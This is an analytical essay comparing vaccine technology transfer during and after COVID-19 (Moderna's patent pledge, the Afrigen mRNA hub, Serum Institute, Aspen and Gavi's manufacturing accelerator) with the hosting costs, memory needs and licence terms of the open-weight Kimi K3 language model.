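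The failure to use the 2022 decision does not settle the question, because both sides had reason to expect it. ITIF held that manufacturers did not need the permission. For supporters of the original proposal, the decision left out trade secrets and treatments, and it came when vaccines were about to be in surplus. Judging their proposal by that decision would be a mistake, like judging open-weight releases by a model that came out after better ones had become cheap to rent. The Biolyse case came closer to a real test, because a manufacturer and a buyer were both ready to proceed in the spring of 2021. But Biolyse did not get a licence, so it never showed whether it could make the vaccine.

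## The mRNA technology transfer hub in South Africa

Biolyse never got permission to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Moderna did permit others to make its vaccine, but didn't share the knowledge of how to make it. In 2021 the WHO organised an attempt to copy the vaccine without Moderna's help. Afrigen, a small biotechnology company in Cape Town, led the work and had a laboratory version in about six months, but that version never reached human trials.

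### Moderna's pledge

On 8 October 2020, two months before its vaccine reached the public, Moderna (2020) promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents "against those making vaccines intended to combat the pandemic" while the pandemic lasted. It also offered anyone who asked a license to use the patents after the pandemic.

The promise covered only patents. Moderna did not offer to share data, train anyone or supply materials. On the day of the promise, Doctors Without Borders (2020) objected that manufacturers would also need know-how and technology. Moderna also could not waive patents it did not own. *From lab to mass production* lists other owners of mRNA and lipid technology, including the University of Pennsylvania, Arbutus and Genevant, and describes some as quick to sue. Moderna did not define when the pandemic would be over.

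On 7 March 2022, Moderna (2022) made the promise permanent for 92 poorer countries and ended it everywhere else. A company could make the vaccine in or for those countries, provided it was used only there. Moderna argued that supply was no longer a problem in other countries, and it expected manufacturers there to take a licence on commercial terms. South Africa, Brazil and Argentina were not on the list. A South African factory could therefore export the vaccine to Kenya but needed a licence to sell it at home. Contreras (2022) argues in *No Take-Backs* that Moderna cannot withdraw its original promise.

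### How an mRNA vaccine is made

An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for a protein from the virus. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

Production starts with a DNA template. Engineers insert the sequence into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and then extract and purify the plasmids. Stanford University had published the sequence of Moderna's vaccine. *From lab to mass production* points out that Moderna chooses parts of its sequences by screening methods that it keeps secret, but anyone copying a finished vaccine can read its sequence. Purifying plasmids to the standard that human trials require takes more experience. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) hosted Afrigen's scientists for training in this.

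Enzymes then copy the template into mRNA in a tank of chemical building blocks. Published research had already settled the main design features. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* describes a modified building block that greatly reduces unwanted immune reactions, a "cap" that cells need in order to read the mRNA, and a tail that stabilizes it. The scarce inputs were physical. The Medicines Patent Pool (2023) reported long waits for equipment and disposable parts, few raw materials of the required grade, and little technical support from local suppliers.

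Purification removes leftover DNA, enzymes and faulty mRNA. Standard methods either fail at large volumes or remove only certain impurities, so manufacturers combine several of them in ways they keep secret.

Gurgula and Hull consider the next step, packing the mRNA into fatty particles, the hardest. *From lab to mass production* treats the proportions of the four fats as a secret, but the Medicines Patent Pool states that Afrigen took the composition from public information. Afrigen bought a mixing device from Precision NanoSystems, a Canadian company that also sells its own blend of fats. *‘Our project, your problem?’* (Herder and Benavides, 2024) quotes Caryn Fenner, Afrigen's scientific director, asking "what was all the hype about really?" But that was at laboratory scale. For manufacturing, Afrigen switched to a different machine that was simpler and cheaper to run.

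Filling vials is the least complicated step, but it is still slow to teach. When Pfizer transferred its filling process to the contractor Thermo Fisher, 24 Pfizer employees spent seven months on the work, and the companies exchanged more than 500 confidential files. Such a transfer typically takes about 18 months.

Manufacturers need quality control throughout the process because small deviations can change the strength or purity of a batch. They test every batch, using techniques and reference samples that outsiders may not have. Afrigen had to develop 14 test methods of its own.

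### Afrigen's laboratory copy

In April 2021, the WHO invited companies to host a hub that would learn to make mRNA vaccines and teach other manufacturers. In June it chose a South African consortium. Afrigen would develop the process; Biovac, a larger vaccine company in Cape Town, would scale it up; and the South African Medical Research Council would organise research. The Medicines Patent Pool, which had until then mainly negotiated drug licences, raised the money and wrote the contracts.

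The consortium drew up its original budget on the assumption that an established mRNA company would provide the technology, but Moderna, Pfizer, BioNTech and CureVac all declined. "They didn't even want to talk," Afrigen's chief executive, Petro Terblanche, told Herder and Benavides. The hub settled on Moderna's vaccine because of the pledge, and because publicly funded research had made much of the science openly available.

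By October 2021 Afrigen was "reverse-engineering" the vaccine under patent law's research exemption, Fenner told Medical Xpress (2021). Scientists at the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits) designed the plasmid from published information, and Afrigen worked out the manufacturing process itself. Afrigen had produced its first batches by 3 February 2022, when it signed a €39 million grant agreement, according to Medical Xpress' *Cash deal for Africa's innovative mRNA vaccine* (2022). It called the vaccine AfriVac 2121.

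Manufacturers measure an mRNA batch by the volume of the reaction that makes it. Afrigen went from 10 millilitres to 100, then reached one litre, its target for early human trials, by October 2023, according to the Medicines Patent Pool (2023). A litre yields roughly two to five grams of mRNA. Moderna's original dose contained 100 micrograms, so a one-litre batch would make 20,000–50,000 doses before losses. Even a batch every day would produce fewer than 20 million doses a year, whereas Moderna had made more than 825 million by March 2022.

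The vaccine produced an immune response in mice. The programme then sent it to a laboratory in Marseille for tests on hamsters, because outsiders would have been slow to trust Afrigen's own results. The Medicines Patent Pool's *mRNA Technology Transfer First Face-to-Face Meeting* (2023) describes the vaccine as highly protective in animals and comparable to commercial mRNA vaccines.

Terblanche told Health Policy Watch that clinical development might go faster if Afrigen's vaccine was equivalent to Moderna's, but that any differences would mean longer trials. She said approval could take another three years without Moderna's cooperation. Afrigen was like an AI laboratory that has a rival's research paper but not the rival's model weights.

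### From the laboratory to the factory

Vaccine for human trials has to come from a plant that meets good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules on equipment, records and testing. Afrigen expected to have made and tested GMP batches by August 2022. In early 2022 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, expected trials to begin late that year and approval to follow in 2024, as Devex reported. The Medicines Patent Pool thought the programme would be able to support itself by 2026.

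| Milestone | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GMP production at Afrigen | August 2022 | Plant certified in May 2026 |
| Human trials of AfriVac 2121 | Late 2022 | Discontinued before they began |
| Approval | 2024 | None |
| Programme needs no more donor money | 2026 | Now planned for 2030 |

*‘Failure was Never an Option’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Afrigen was the first African facility certified to make experimental biological products for Phase I and II trials. The certificate does not cover vaccines for sale.

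The WHO and its regional office for the Americas had meanwhile selected 15 manufacturers in 15 countries to receive the technology. War has prevented the Ukrainian manufacturer from proceeding, and Brazil's Bio-Manguinhos developed its own process. The Medicines Patent Pool's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that the other 13 have received training at Afrigen, exceeding the target of ten. But training is an early step, and Herder and Benavides describe Afrigen's course as lasting three days. By October 2026 only four of the 13 had shown they could carry out the process, the same number as in the annual report five months earlier. Three more planned to do so by the end of the year and the remaining six by mid-2027.

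These demonstrations are still small. Biovac worked at one litre, and Sinergium in Argentina and Biological E in India worked at 100 millilitres. Biovac is developing a larger process, and the programme's goal is ten litres. It is also building a plant in Cape Town, due in 2028, which will raise its capacity to 500 million doses a year. Burger (2026), in *AfDB provides $15m to Biovac for new multi-vaccine production facility*, lists the vaccines planned for the plant: cholera first, then polio, pneumonia and meningitis. All of them use older technologies than mRNA.

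### Why it took so long

Moderna's refusal to help slowed the hub. Tedros said in 2022 that the hub would have moved faster if an mRNA company had shared its know-how. Moderna could have saved Afrigen from having to design the process and prove from scratch that the vaccine worked, since Moderna's clinical data might have shortened the trials. But instructions from Moderna would not have supplied the missing equipment and raw materials, and the Thermo Fisher case suggests that a transfer takes many months even when the owner is willing.

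Afrigen was also short of money. By early 2024 donors had pledged $117 million to the whole programme and paid $89 million, and more than a quarter of the allocated money was for the partner companies. By comparison, Moderna raised over $1.9 billion from private investors to expand its manufacturing. Some of the donations came with awkward conditions. Germany, for example, paid for a post at the hub that only German or French citizens could hold, and Afrigen could not fill it.

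Slow regulators are a less convincing explanation for the delay. In October 2022, South Africa's regulator reached the WHO standard needed for an emergency listing, but Afrigen had no clinical-grade vaccine to submit. Patents didn't cause the delay either, because the research exemption covered Afrigen until it began selling, though they could still have blocked sales later. Of 159 mRNA patent filings since 2006 in the programme's countries, 56 dated from 2020–2022. The programme does not guarantee its partners that they are free to sell what they make.

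Demand then fell. Engineering News' *World Health Organisation is transferring mRNA vaccine expertise to South Africa* reports that in April 2023 the hub was already reviewing whether it still needed to concentrate on COVID-19. Moderna, which had the know-how, the patents and far more money than Afrigen, planned in March 2022 to spend up to $500 million on a plant in Kenya that would make up to 500 million doses a year for Africa. It later dropped the plan while pulling back from COVID-19 vaccines, according to Health Policy Watch's *Moderna’s ‘Disappointing’ Pull Back from Kenya Highlights Complexity of Expanding Vaccine Manufacturing*. Weak demand is therefore enough to explain why nobody finished a COVID-19 vaccine after 2022, but not why Afrigen had nothing to sell in 2021 and early 2022, when buyers were desperate. Missing know-how, materials and money better explain that earlier period,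 though the evidence does not show how much each contributed.

### Were a hundred factories standing idle?

Campaigners for the waiver extended their argument about unused factories to mRNA vaccines. GISWatch's *Advocacy in times of TRIPS waiver* cites a study that identified 120 capable manufacturers as proof that the global South did not lack capacity. Medicines Law & Policy added the condition "with technology transfer" in its headline about the study. That condition matters because a firm with clean rooms and filling lines may have nobody who has made mRNA.

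*From lab to mass production* argues that the main bottleneck was a shortage of experienced people. Lonza, one of the world's leading contract manufacturers, needed 100 more experts when it started producing for Moderna in 2021. Afrigen's chief executive said the company needed about 1,000 specialists. Pfizer also had to close its Belgian plant for four weeks to refit it, and validating a site can take up to a year.

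By a rough calculation, the transfers would have occupied 2,880 people at once if each of the 120 companies had needed a team as large as the one Pfizer assigned to Thermo Fisher. That team taught only the filling step. Moderna's entire workforce in March 2022 was a little over 3,000. Retired staff, public institutes and newly trained manufacturers could have done some of the teaching, but not enough for 120 companies within a few months.

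The hub's record also counts against the idea that permission alone would have started the idle factories, but it is a poor test of what those factories could have done with the owner's help. The 13 partners were learning a process that Afrigen was still developing, some had never brought a vaccine to market, and after 2022 they had little reason to hurry. Lonza did produce the vaccine once Moderna had shown it how, which partly supports the campaigners. Probably far more companies could have done the same than the handful that got the chance, but far fewer than 120.

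### What the programme built besides vaccines

The programme has supported training for more than 100 scientists and set up four research consortia and ten product development projects. Its partners are working on tuberculosis, HIV, pandemic influenza and other diseases. Sinergium is testing an H5N1 bird flu vaccine in animals. Chemists at Wits are using renewable materials to develop lipids for the particles, which might also free the programme from other companies' lipid patents. The Marseille laboratory agreed to transfer its hamster test to South Africa so that later vaccines would not have to go abroad for testing.

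Herder and Benavides interviewed 35 people connected with the programme in 2023 and early 2024. They consider its knowledge sharing unusual for the drug industry. Partners get royalty-free rights to use the technology in low- and middle-income countries, and must share their own inventions in return. Bio-Manguinhos did not sign the agreement. One of its managers thought it unjust to give foreign commercial companies free access to work paid for by the Brazilian government.

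The study is much more critical of how the programme is run. The programme limits what partners can charge only for vaccines against a declared international health emergency, where the maximum is 20% above production cost. None of the diseases they were working on qualified at the time. The Medicines Patent Pool also acted as an intermediary between Afrigen and the companies learning from it. Amin Khan of Afrigen, who had more than 30 years in the industry, objected that people who teach a process should work in the plant that uses it. He thought that this, rather than the science, would be the reason if the programme failed.

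Judgements of the programme depend partly on its purpose. *From lab to mass production* judges it insufficient as a pandemic response because it could deliver only after the need had passed. Martin Friede, who coordinated the WHO's vaccine research, set a lower standard and would count it a success if a handful of the manufacturers managed to make mRNA vaccines. The programme itself aims by 2030 to have self-supporting production in at least ten countries and the capacity to make 1.9 billion doses in a pandemic.

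To keep factories ready for that, the partners need products to sell in the meantime. Cullinan reports that their vaccines will probably cost more than those of large established companies, so governments would have to choose to pay extra. Wits University's *mRNA vaccine technology is key to Africa’s public health independence* (2026) reports that 1% of Africa's vaccines are made locally. Terblanche told Herder and Benavides that she had chosen Afrigen's 11 target diseases by medical need, without considering the market. After funders rejected several of the proposals, she conceded that she would have to set priorities.

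## Licensed COVID-19 vaccines at the Serum Institute and Aspen

AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson gave other manufacturers the help that Moderna refused to give Afrigen. The Serum Institute of India made about a billion doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine by late 2021, but from March to November that year the Indian government let almost none leave the country. In South Africa, Aspen won the right to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine across the continent but never received an order.

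### What Serum received and how much it made

The University of Oxford developed the AstraZeneca vaccine, which is a viral vector vaccine. It uses a chimpanzee cold virus, altered so that it cannot multiply in people, to carry the gene for the coronavirus's spike protein into the body's cells. Manufacturers grow human cells in large tanks, infect them with the altered virus, let the virus multiply, then purify it and fill vials.

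Serum already made more vaccine doses than any other company, so it had tanks, filling lines and people used to running them. It didn't have the vaccine itself, so Oxford and AstraZeneca supplied the starting material, the production process and legal permission. The first vial of starting material reached Serum's plant in Pune in May 2020, about a month before the licence became public. The University of Oxford (2020) then announced that Serum would supply one billion doses to low- and middle-income countries, 400 million of them before the end of the year, and put AstraZeneca's planned worldwide capacity at two billion doses.

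Serum missed the first deadline badly, with only about 50 million doses in stock at the end of 2020. India did not approve the vaccine until January 2021. Serum was making 60–70 million doses a month that spring and about 240 million a month by late 2021. It passed one billion doses in November, about 17 months after the announcement. AstraZeneca and all its partners had supplied about two billion by then, so roughly half came from Serum, although University of Oxford's *Oxford vaccine reaches one billion doses released* (2021) counts more than 20 manufacturing sites.

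Serum also had a buyer before it had an approved product. In August and September 2020, the Gates Foundation provided $300 million through Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, so Serum could start making up to 200 million doses at no more than $3 each. The order covered AstraZeneca's vaccine and another from Novavax. Serum therefore had all the complements at once. No other manufacturer in a poorer country had them all for a Western COVID-19 vaccine at a similar scale.

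### India's export restrictions

COVAX, which Gavi helped to run, relied heavily on Serum. In February 2021, it forecast 337 million doses for the first half of the year, with 240 million (71%) to come from Serum. Nearly all the rest was the same vaccine from AstraZeneca's other plants. Serum was an understandable choice because its doses were cheap, could be stored in an ordinary refrigerator, and had not already been promised to rich countries.

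In March 2021 infections in India began to climb steeply, and the government stopped allowing large vaccine exports, though it never published a formal ban. On 25 March Gavi told countries that up to 90 million doses due in March and April would be late. COVAX had by then received 28 million doses from Serum. By the end of June COVAX was 190 million doses short of its plan, and Serum did not resume deliveries to it until 26 November.

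Serum's contracts did not prevent the delays. AstraZeneca sent the company a legal notice over them, but neither company could overrule the Indian government. Serum also depended on other governments. In April its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, publicly asked President Biden to lift restrictions on US exports of vaccine raw materials. Italy had also held doses back, blocking a shipment of AstraZeneca's vaccine to Australia a few weeks earlier.

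The doses held back by the restrictions went to people in India, a lower-middle-income country that was one of the licence's intended beneficiaries and was suffering a terrible wave of deaths. Another government would probably have done the same. But for an African health ministry waiting on COVAX, moving production from Britain to India had replaced one distant supplier with another. Abbott counts the partnership with Serum as a success and the export ban as a limit on what reached COVAX, and both judgements seem right. The licence greatly increased the world's supply of doses, but it also gave the Indian government the power to decide who got them first.

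A country that rents an open-weight model from one foreign host runs a similar risk. Unlike COVAX, which could not move Serum's production tanks, the country can take the same weights to another host.

Gavi still relies on the Serum Institute for emergency supply. In November 2026 it agreed to buy up to 1.5 million doses of a vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola disease, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Signs Agreement With Serum Institute of India to Secure Rapid Access* (2026). Serum and Oxford developed the vaccine using the same chimpanzee virus as their COVID-19 vaccine. The purchase depends on trial results and regulatory approval.

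By the time exports resumed, Serum was running out of customers. In December 2021 it announced that it would cut production by at least half because it had no new orders, and it soon stopped production altogether. About 100 million doses later expired in storage. Serum could absorb the loss because it had dozens of other vaccines to sell.

### Aspen's licence without orders

Aspen, South Africa's largest drug company, initially had a narrower role. Under an agreement announced in November 2020, Johnson & Johnson would ship the finished vaccine substance to Aspen's plant in Gqeberha, where Aspen would mix it to the right strength, fill vials and pack them. The plant had capacity for about 300 million doses a year. Johnson & Johnson owned the product throughout and decided where it went.

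Two episodes in 2021 showed the limits of that arrangement. In June, South Africa's regulator refused to release about two million doses because the substance had come from the American plant with the contamination problem. Aspen was not at fault, but it had no other source. In August, it emerged that Johnson & Johnson was sending millions of doses filled in Gqeberha to Europe while South Africa was still waiting for most of its own order. South Africa could not restrict exports as India had, because its purchase contract had required it to give up that right. After an outcry, the African Union announced that European countries would send doses back and that Aspen's output would stay in Africa.

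The fuller licence of 8 March 2022 let Aspen sell the vaccine throughout Africa under its own brand, Aspenovax. This gave it control over sales that Serum's neighbours and COVAX had lacked a year before. Aspen still did not make the vaccine substance, which Johnson & Johnson continued to supply.

Aspen received no orders, and by early May it was warning publicly that it had no reason to keep the production lines. The African Union had already ordered 220 million doses directly from Johnson & Johnson in 2021, and COVAX had more vaccine than countries were asking for. Abbott notes that safety concerns also came to limit the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. African leaders had called for local production throughout the pandemic, but none had signed a contract that obliged anyone to buy locally made doses.

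Aspen switched the capacity to other sterile products, including insulin for the Danish company Novo Nordisk. In August 2022 it also signed an agreement to fill and sell four routine vaccines in Africa, for which Serum was to supply the vaccine substance.

Aspenovax probably failed because of timing, since with a licence in early 2021 Aspen would have found desperate buyers. But between pandemics Aspen, like the mRNA programme's partners, would have had to compete with larger producers such as Serum, whose volumes let it charge very little. When the orders failed to come, Aspen moved its equipment and staff to work for paying customers, and South Africa lost a place where it could have had COVID-19 vaccine filled at short notice.

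### Gavi's payments to African manufacturers

The main international response has been the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, which Gavi launched in June 2024 and plans to run for ten years. It pays manufacturers a lump sum when the WHO prequalifies a vaccine, which means certifying its quality, safety and efficacy. UNICEF buys only prequalified vaccines for Gavi's programmes. Manufacturers that win a UNICEF tender also receive a payment on top of the tender price for each dose they deliver. Gavi's *AVMA+ Addendum to Key Terms* (2026) sets the rates, which are higher for a list of priority vaccines and for mRNA and viral vector technology.

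| Work done in Africa | Lump sum | Top-up per dose |
|---|---|---|
| Making the vaccine substance with mRNA or viral vectors | $25 million | $0.50 |
| Making the substance of another priority vaccine | $20 million | $0.50 |
| Making the substance of any other vaccine Gavi supports | None | $0.40 |
| Filling vials only | $10 million, priority vaccines only | $0.30, up to $1 per vial |

A manufacturer's total is therefore

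payment = *L* + *r* × *D*

where *L* is the lump sum, *r* is the top-up and *D* is the number of doses it delivers, up to a limit of $250 million per company, or $50 million for filling alone. Biovac, one of the mRNA programme's partners, shows what this could be worth. It hopes to make 30–40 million doses of cholera vaccine a year from late 2028, as Imray (2026), in *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production*, reports. If it gets prequalification and sells 40 million doses a year through UNICEF, it would receive $20 million once and then $20 million a year.

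For Aspenovax, *D* was zero. The top-up makes it easier for an African company to underbid Serum, but it does not require anyone to order, and a company that loses the tender gets no per-dose payment. Aspen's original contract work would not have qualified, because the company that holds the WHO prequalification must control any plant that only fills vials.

The initial budget was $1 billion, with $250 million for lump sums and $750 million for top-ups. Gavi had paid none of it by 2 July 2026, when Semafor's *Africa’s vaccine sovereignty goal is set for its biggest hurdle* (2026) reported that the first payment was expected in the second half of the year. No payment had been reported by early December.

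Some delay was built in, since the money follows approval and sales. Gavi's *African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator (AVMA)* (2025) records 18 expressions of interest from manufacturers against a target of five, and 13 technology transfers under way. It attributes most of the lost time to slow approvals and technical problems. Gavi expects only three African manufacturers to reach prequalification within five years. It also acknowledges that it had cut back its own plans for 2026–2030, which reduced the volumes it would buy of some vaccines and pushed down prices, shrinking the market that it was subsidising new producers to enter.

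In July 2026 Gavi's board approved another $189 million. Unlike the earlier funding, $139 million of this will buy African-made vaccines outright, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive, Targets 500 Million More Children* (2026). Countries will receive these doses in addition to those from Gavi's ordinary budget, so governments do not have to give up cheaper vaccines to get them. Gavi (2026) had proposed buying up to 70 million doses, which works out at about $2 each. The remaining $50 million goes to the WHO, the African Medicines Agency and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, partly to deal with the regulatory delays. This comes closer to what Aspen needed in 2022, although $139 million will not keep several factories busy for long.

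Gavi wants the Accelerator to support purchases of at least 800 million African-made doses by 2035, but Africa needs more than a billion doses every year. The African Union wants 60% of the doses Africa needs to be made on the continent by 2040.

Critics object that the money arrives too late to help the manufacturers that need it most. Semafor cites Els Torreele and Heather Sherwin, who argue that payment on prequalification favours large international producers with enough capital to reach that stage, while newer African companies need help with research, trials and regulatory paperwork. The campaign group Wemos wants more support for full technology transfer. Gavi seems to partly agree with the critics, since it is working with the financing company MedAccess on ways to advance money to manufacturers. But paying earlier means funding some factories that never make a usable vaccine, the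 risk that payment by results was meant to avoid.

Biovac has a better chance than Aspen had. It acquired its cholera vaccine technology from the International Vaccine Institute in South Korea, and cholera vaccine has been scarce since about 2022, so buyers are waiting. Trial data are due by June 2027. The European Investment Bank has lent €75 million towards the new plant. Imray reports that the plant could make around 150 million doses a year, while other accounts give 500 million.

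Aspen is preparing to make alimatravir, a monthly HIV prevention pill, before trials have shown that it works. The South African government may still buy the pill from a cheaper supplier abroad, according to allAfrica's *SA Company Prepares to Make the Monthly Anti-HIV Pill* (2026).

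## Kimi K3: a frontier-scale open-weight release

Even with AstraZeneca's full help, Serum needed about eight months to get from its first vial of starting material to an approved vaccine. Kimi K3, a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, spread much faster. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, and other companies were selling access to the model the same day. But K3 was the largest open-weight model anyone had released, and few of the people free to download it could run it.

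### From launch to release

Moonshot opened K3 to customers on 16 July through its apps and its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It promised to release the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model trailed the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in overall performance. The gap was small on many tests. On FrontierSWE, a set of hard software engineering tasks, K3 scored 81.2, compared with 86.6 for Fable 5 and 71.3 for Sol.

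Three days after the launch, Moonshot ran short of compute. Requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and were close to the limit of its machines, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). The company stopped accepting new retail subscriptions and kept its capacity for existing subscribers. No other company could serve the excess requests because none had the weights yet.

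Moonshot released the weights on the promised day. It also published a technical report and some of its infrastructure, including fast code for parts of the calculation and a library for moving data between chips (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). On the same day, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to different hosts, already listed seven providers. By 30 July, customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud could use K3 through the host Fireworks (TechNode, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026).

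### How much memory K3 needs

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits (half a byte) each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes (TB), but the published files take up 1.56 TB. The architecture described in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* accounts for the difference.

K3 is a mixture of experts. In 92 of its 93 layers, it has 896 separate blocks of weights, called experts, and uses 16 of them for any one token. Each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 weights, so the experts contain

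92 × 896 × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 2.72 trillion weights

Moonshot stores these weights at four bits each, plus an eight-bit scaling factor for every group of 32, which comes to 4.25 bits per weight and 1.45 TB. The model uses the other 55 billion or so weights for every token. At 16 bits each, they add 0.11 TB, for a total of 1.56 TB.

Like DeepSeek V3, K3 needs far less arithmetic than its size suggests. It uses about 104 billion weights to process each token, less than 4% of the model. About 49 billion of these belong to the 16 experts, out of 896, that are used for that token, and the other 55 billion are always in use.

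The rest must still be in memory, because a small component called a router picks the 16 experts in each layer only when a token reaches that layer, and the next token may use a different 16. The experts for a single token take up about 26 gigabytes. A solid-state drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take 2.6 seconds to fetch them, and a long answer can run to thousands of tokens.

A host that serves many people at once has even less scope for leaving experts out. If the router spread tokens evenly and independently, the share of a layer's experts in use at each step would be

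share in use = 1 − (1 − 16/896)^*b*

where *b* is again the number of requests the system serves together. One request uses 1.8% of the experts, 64 requests use 68%, and 256 use 99%. Real requests are less random, since similar texts tend to need the same experts, but a busy host uses nearly the whole model all the time.

| System | Total memory | Left after loading K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 80 GB chips (H100s) | 0.64 TB | Does not fit |
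| Eight 192 GB chips | 1.54 TB | Does not fit, by about 0.02 TB |
| Eight 288 GB chips | 2.30 TB | 0.74 TB |
| Sixty-four 80 GB chips | 5.12 TB | 3.56 TB |

Accelerators usually come in servers of eight. A server with 192 GB chips has slightly too little memory to hold K3's weights, while one with 288 GB chips has some to spare. The model needs the extra memory to store data about the text it has already processed. This data takes up about 27 kilobytes per token on each chip, according to SGLang, whose software many hosts use to run models. K3 accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens, and one request of that length would fill 28 GB on every chip. After loading the weights, each 288 GB chip has about 93 GB left, enough for three such requests. One small host, Featherless, lists K3 with a limit of 32,000 tokens (*Kimi K3*, 2026).

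### Why Moonshot advises 64 accelerators

Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators with fast links between them. One well-equipped server can hold the model, so this advice is about efficiency.

Part of the gain comes from sharing each read of the weights across requests, as with the smaller model in Erdil's calculation. A system serving one request at a time reads about 137 GB of weights per token. With 256 simultaneous requests, it reads nearly the whole model at each step, but that is only 6 GB per token. With 4,096 requests, it reads less than 0.4 GB per token.

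K3 needs an unusually large number of simultaneous requests to keep a chip's arithmetic units busy, because each expert receives only one token in 56 on average. Erdil's example needed about 300 requests, and K3 would need 56 times as many, or 16,800, for each expert to receive 300 tokens. Storing the weights at four bits shortens the time it takes to read them and lowers that number, but it stays in the thousands, and no single server has the memory for that many long conversations.

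On 64 chips, each chip can hold 14 of the 896 experts in every layer, which takes about 23 GB and leaves most of its memory for users' requests. But in every layer, the system has to send each token's data to the chips that hold its 16 experts and then collect the results. Over ordinary network cables, this traffic would take up much of the time saved, so Moonshot specifies a "supernode", a group of accelerators with very fast connections.

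The price of such a system is hard to estimate. A commenter on Hugging Face, the site that distributes the weights, guessed that hardware for K3 would cost about $1 million. The older H100 prices used earlier, $25,000 to buy and $2 an hour to rent, lead to similar estimates. K3 would need at least 24 H100s in three servers, which would cost $600,000 for the chips alone, or about $420,000 a year to rent. Sixty-four H100s would cost $1.6 million to buy or $1.1 million a year to rent. Newer chips cost more, but each does more work.

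Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output. The $1.1 million rent on 64 chips would therefore buy about 75 billion tokens a year from Moonshot, or 205 million a day, before counting the charge for input. An organisation that uses much less than this would save money by paying a host, though it might keep the model in-house for other reasons, such as confidential data. Large hosts easily exceed this volume. Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day across all its models in August, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

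### What the licence allows

Moonshot released its previous flagship, Kimi K2, in July 2025 under a nearly unrestricted licence. The one unusual condition required very large commercial products to display the model's name. The K3 licence keeps that condition and adds another aimed at model hosts.

The Moonshot AI licence defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to the model and letting them control its inputs, settings or training data. A company in that business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months, including revenue unrelated to K3. Without an agreement, the company may use K3 commercially only internally or through Moonshot and its certified partners.

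Most organisations fall outside this rule. A hospital of any size may run K3 for its own staff without asking permission. A bank may build K3 into one feature of its app, but it must display the name "Kimi K3" if the app has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Amazon needs an agreement to sell access to K3, but a start-up doesn't until its revenue passes the threshold.

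Voluntary drug licences usually divide markets by country, whereas Moonshot's terms are the same everywhere and depend on who is selling. On paper they disadvantage no country, but a country without large machines of its own has to buy from a host, and the hardware needed to run K3 is expensive enough that most serious hosts are likely to be over the limit.

### Prices and the 30% request

K3's price barely changed when other providers began to offer it, whereas HIV drugs became much cheaper once Indian companies began to sell copies. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Willison found that most of the seven providers on the first day charged the same. CloudPrice's *Kimi K3*, a price comparison, also lists Azure, Databricks and Fireworks at $3 and $15, with Amazon charging 10% more and DeepInfra 5% less, at $2.85 and $14.25.

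Some users on Hugging Face argue that the licence keeps hosts from undercutting Moonshot by much. They say no company with less than $20 million in revenue could afford the hardware, so every host has to make a deal with Moonshot. This seems partly right, because if a host owed Moonshot 30% of its revenue, it would keep $10.50 of every $15, and any discount would come out of that.

But the similar prices in the first weeks do not prove that the licence caused them. Demand far exceeded supply, so hosts could sell the model at Moonshot's price and had little reason to discount it. In October Moonshot launched a successor of the same size for $2 and $10, a third less than K3, which is better evidence that hosts had room to charge less. But Moonshot may have found cheaper ways to run the model in the meantime or accepted a thinner margin, so the cost of serving K3 remains uncertain.

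The 30% figure comes from a Reuters story of 26 August, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*. Three people familiar with the talks said Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the three companies earned from K3 services. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies. A 30% share would be far more than the usual royalty in the Medicines Patent Pool's licences.

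The two sides still had to agree on the revenue split, what data Moonshot would see, and how to verify the number of tokens sold. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* notes that verification is awkward because the company counting the tokens also owes the money. It adds that cloud platforms normally take a cut from the companies whose products they sell, whereas here the developer wanted a cut from the platforms. The US Treasury Secretary's suggestion of putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist was a further obstacle.

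Amazon agreed to a deal anyway. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon had added K3 to Bedrock, its service for renting models, and was sharing revenue with Moonshot according to use. Alibaba's cloud had a similar arrangement. Moonshot's percentage is not public in either deal. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* calls the Amazon deal the first in which a Chinese developer supplied one of the three big global clouds for a share of revenue.

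### Hosting terms in other releases

Other developers also added conditions in 2026, though many strong models still have none that matter to a host. The table is based on Lambert's October comparison.

| Model | Developer | Terms for companies that host it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | MIT licence, with no revenue limit |
| Gemma 4 | Google | Apache 2.0 licence, with no revenue limit |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Separate agreement above $20 million in revenue |
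| Muse Spark Open | Meta | Separate agreement above $20 million in revenue, plus rules on acceptable use |
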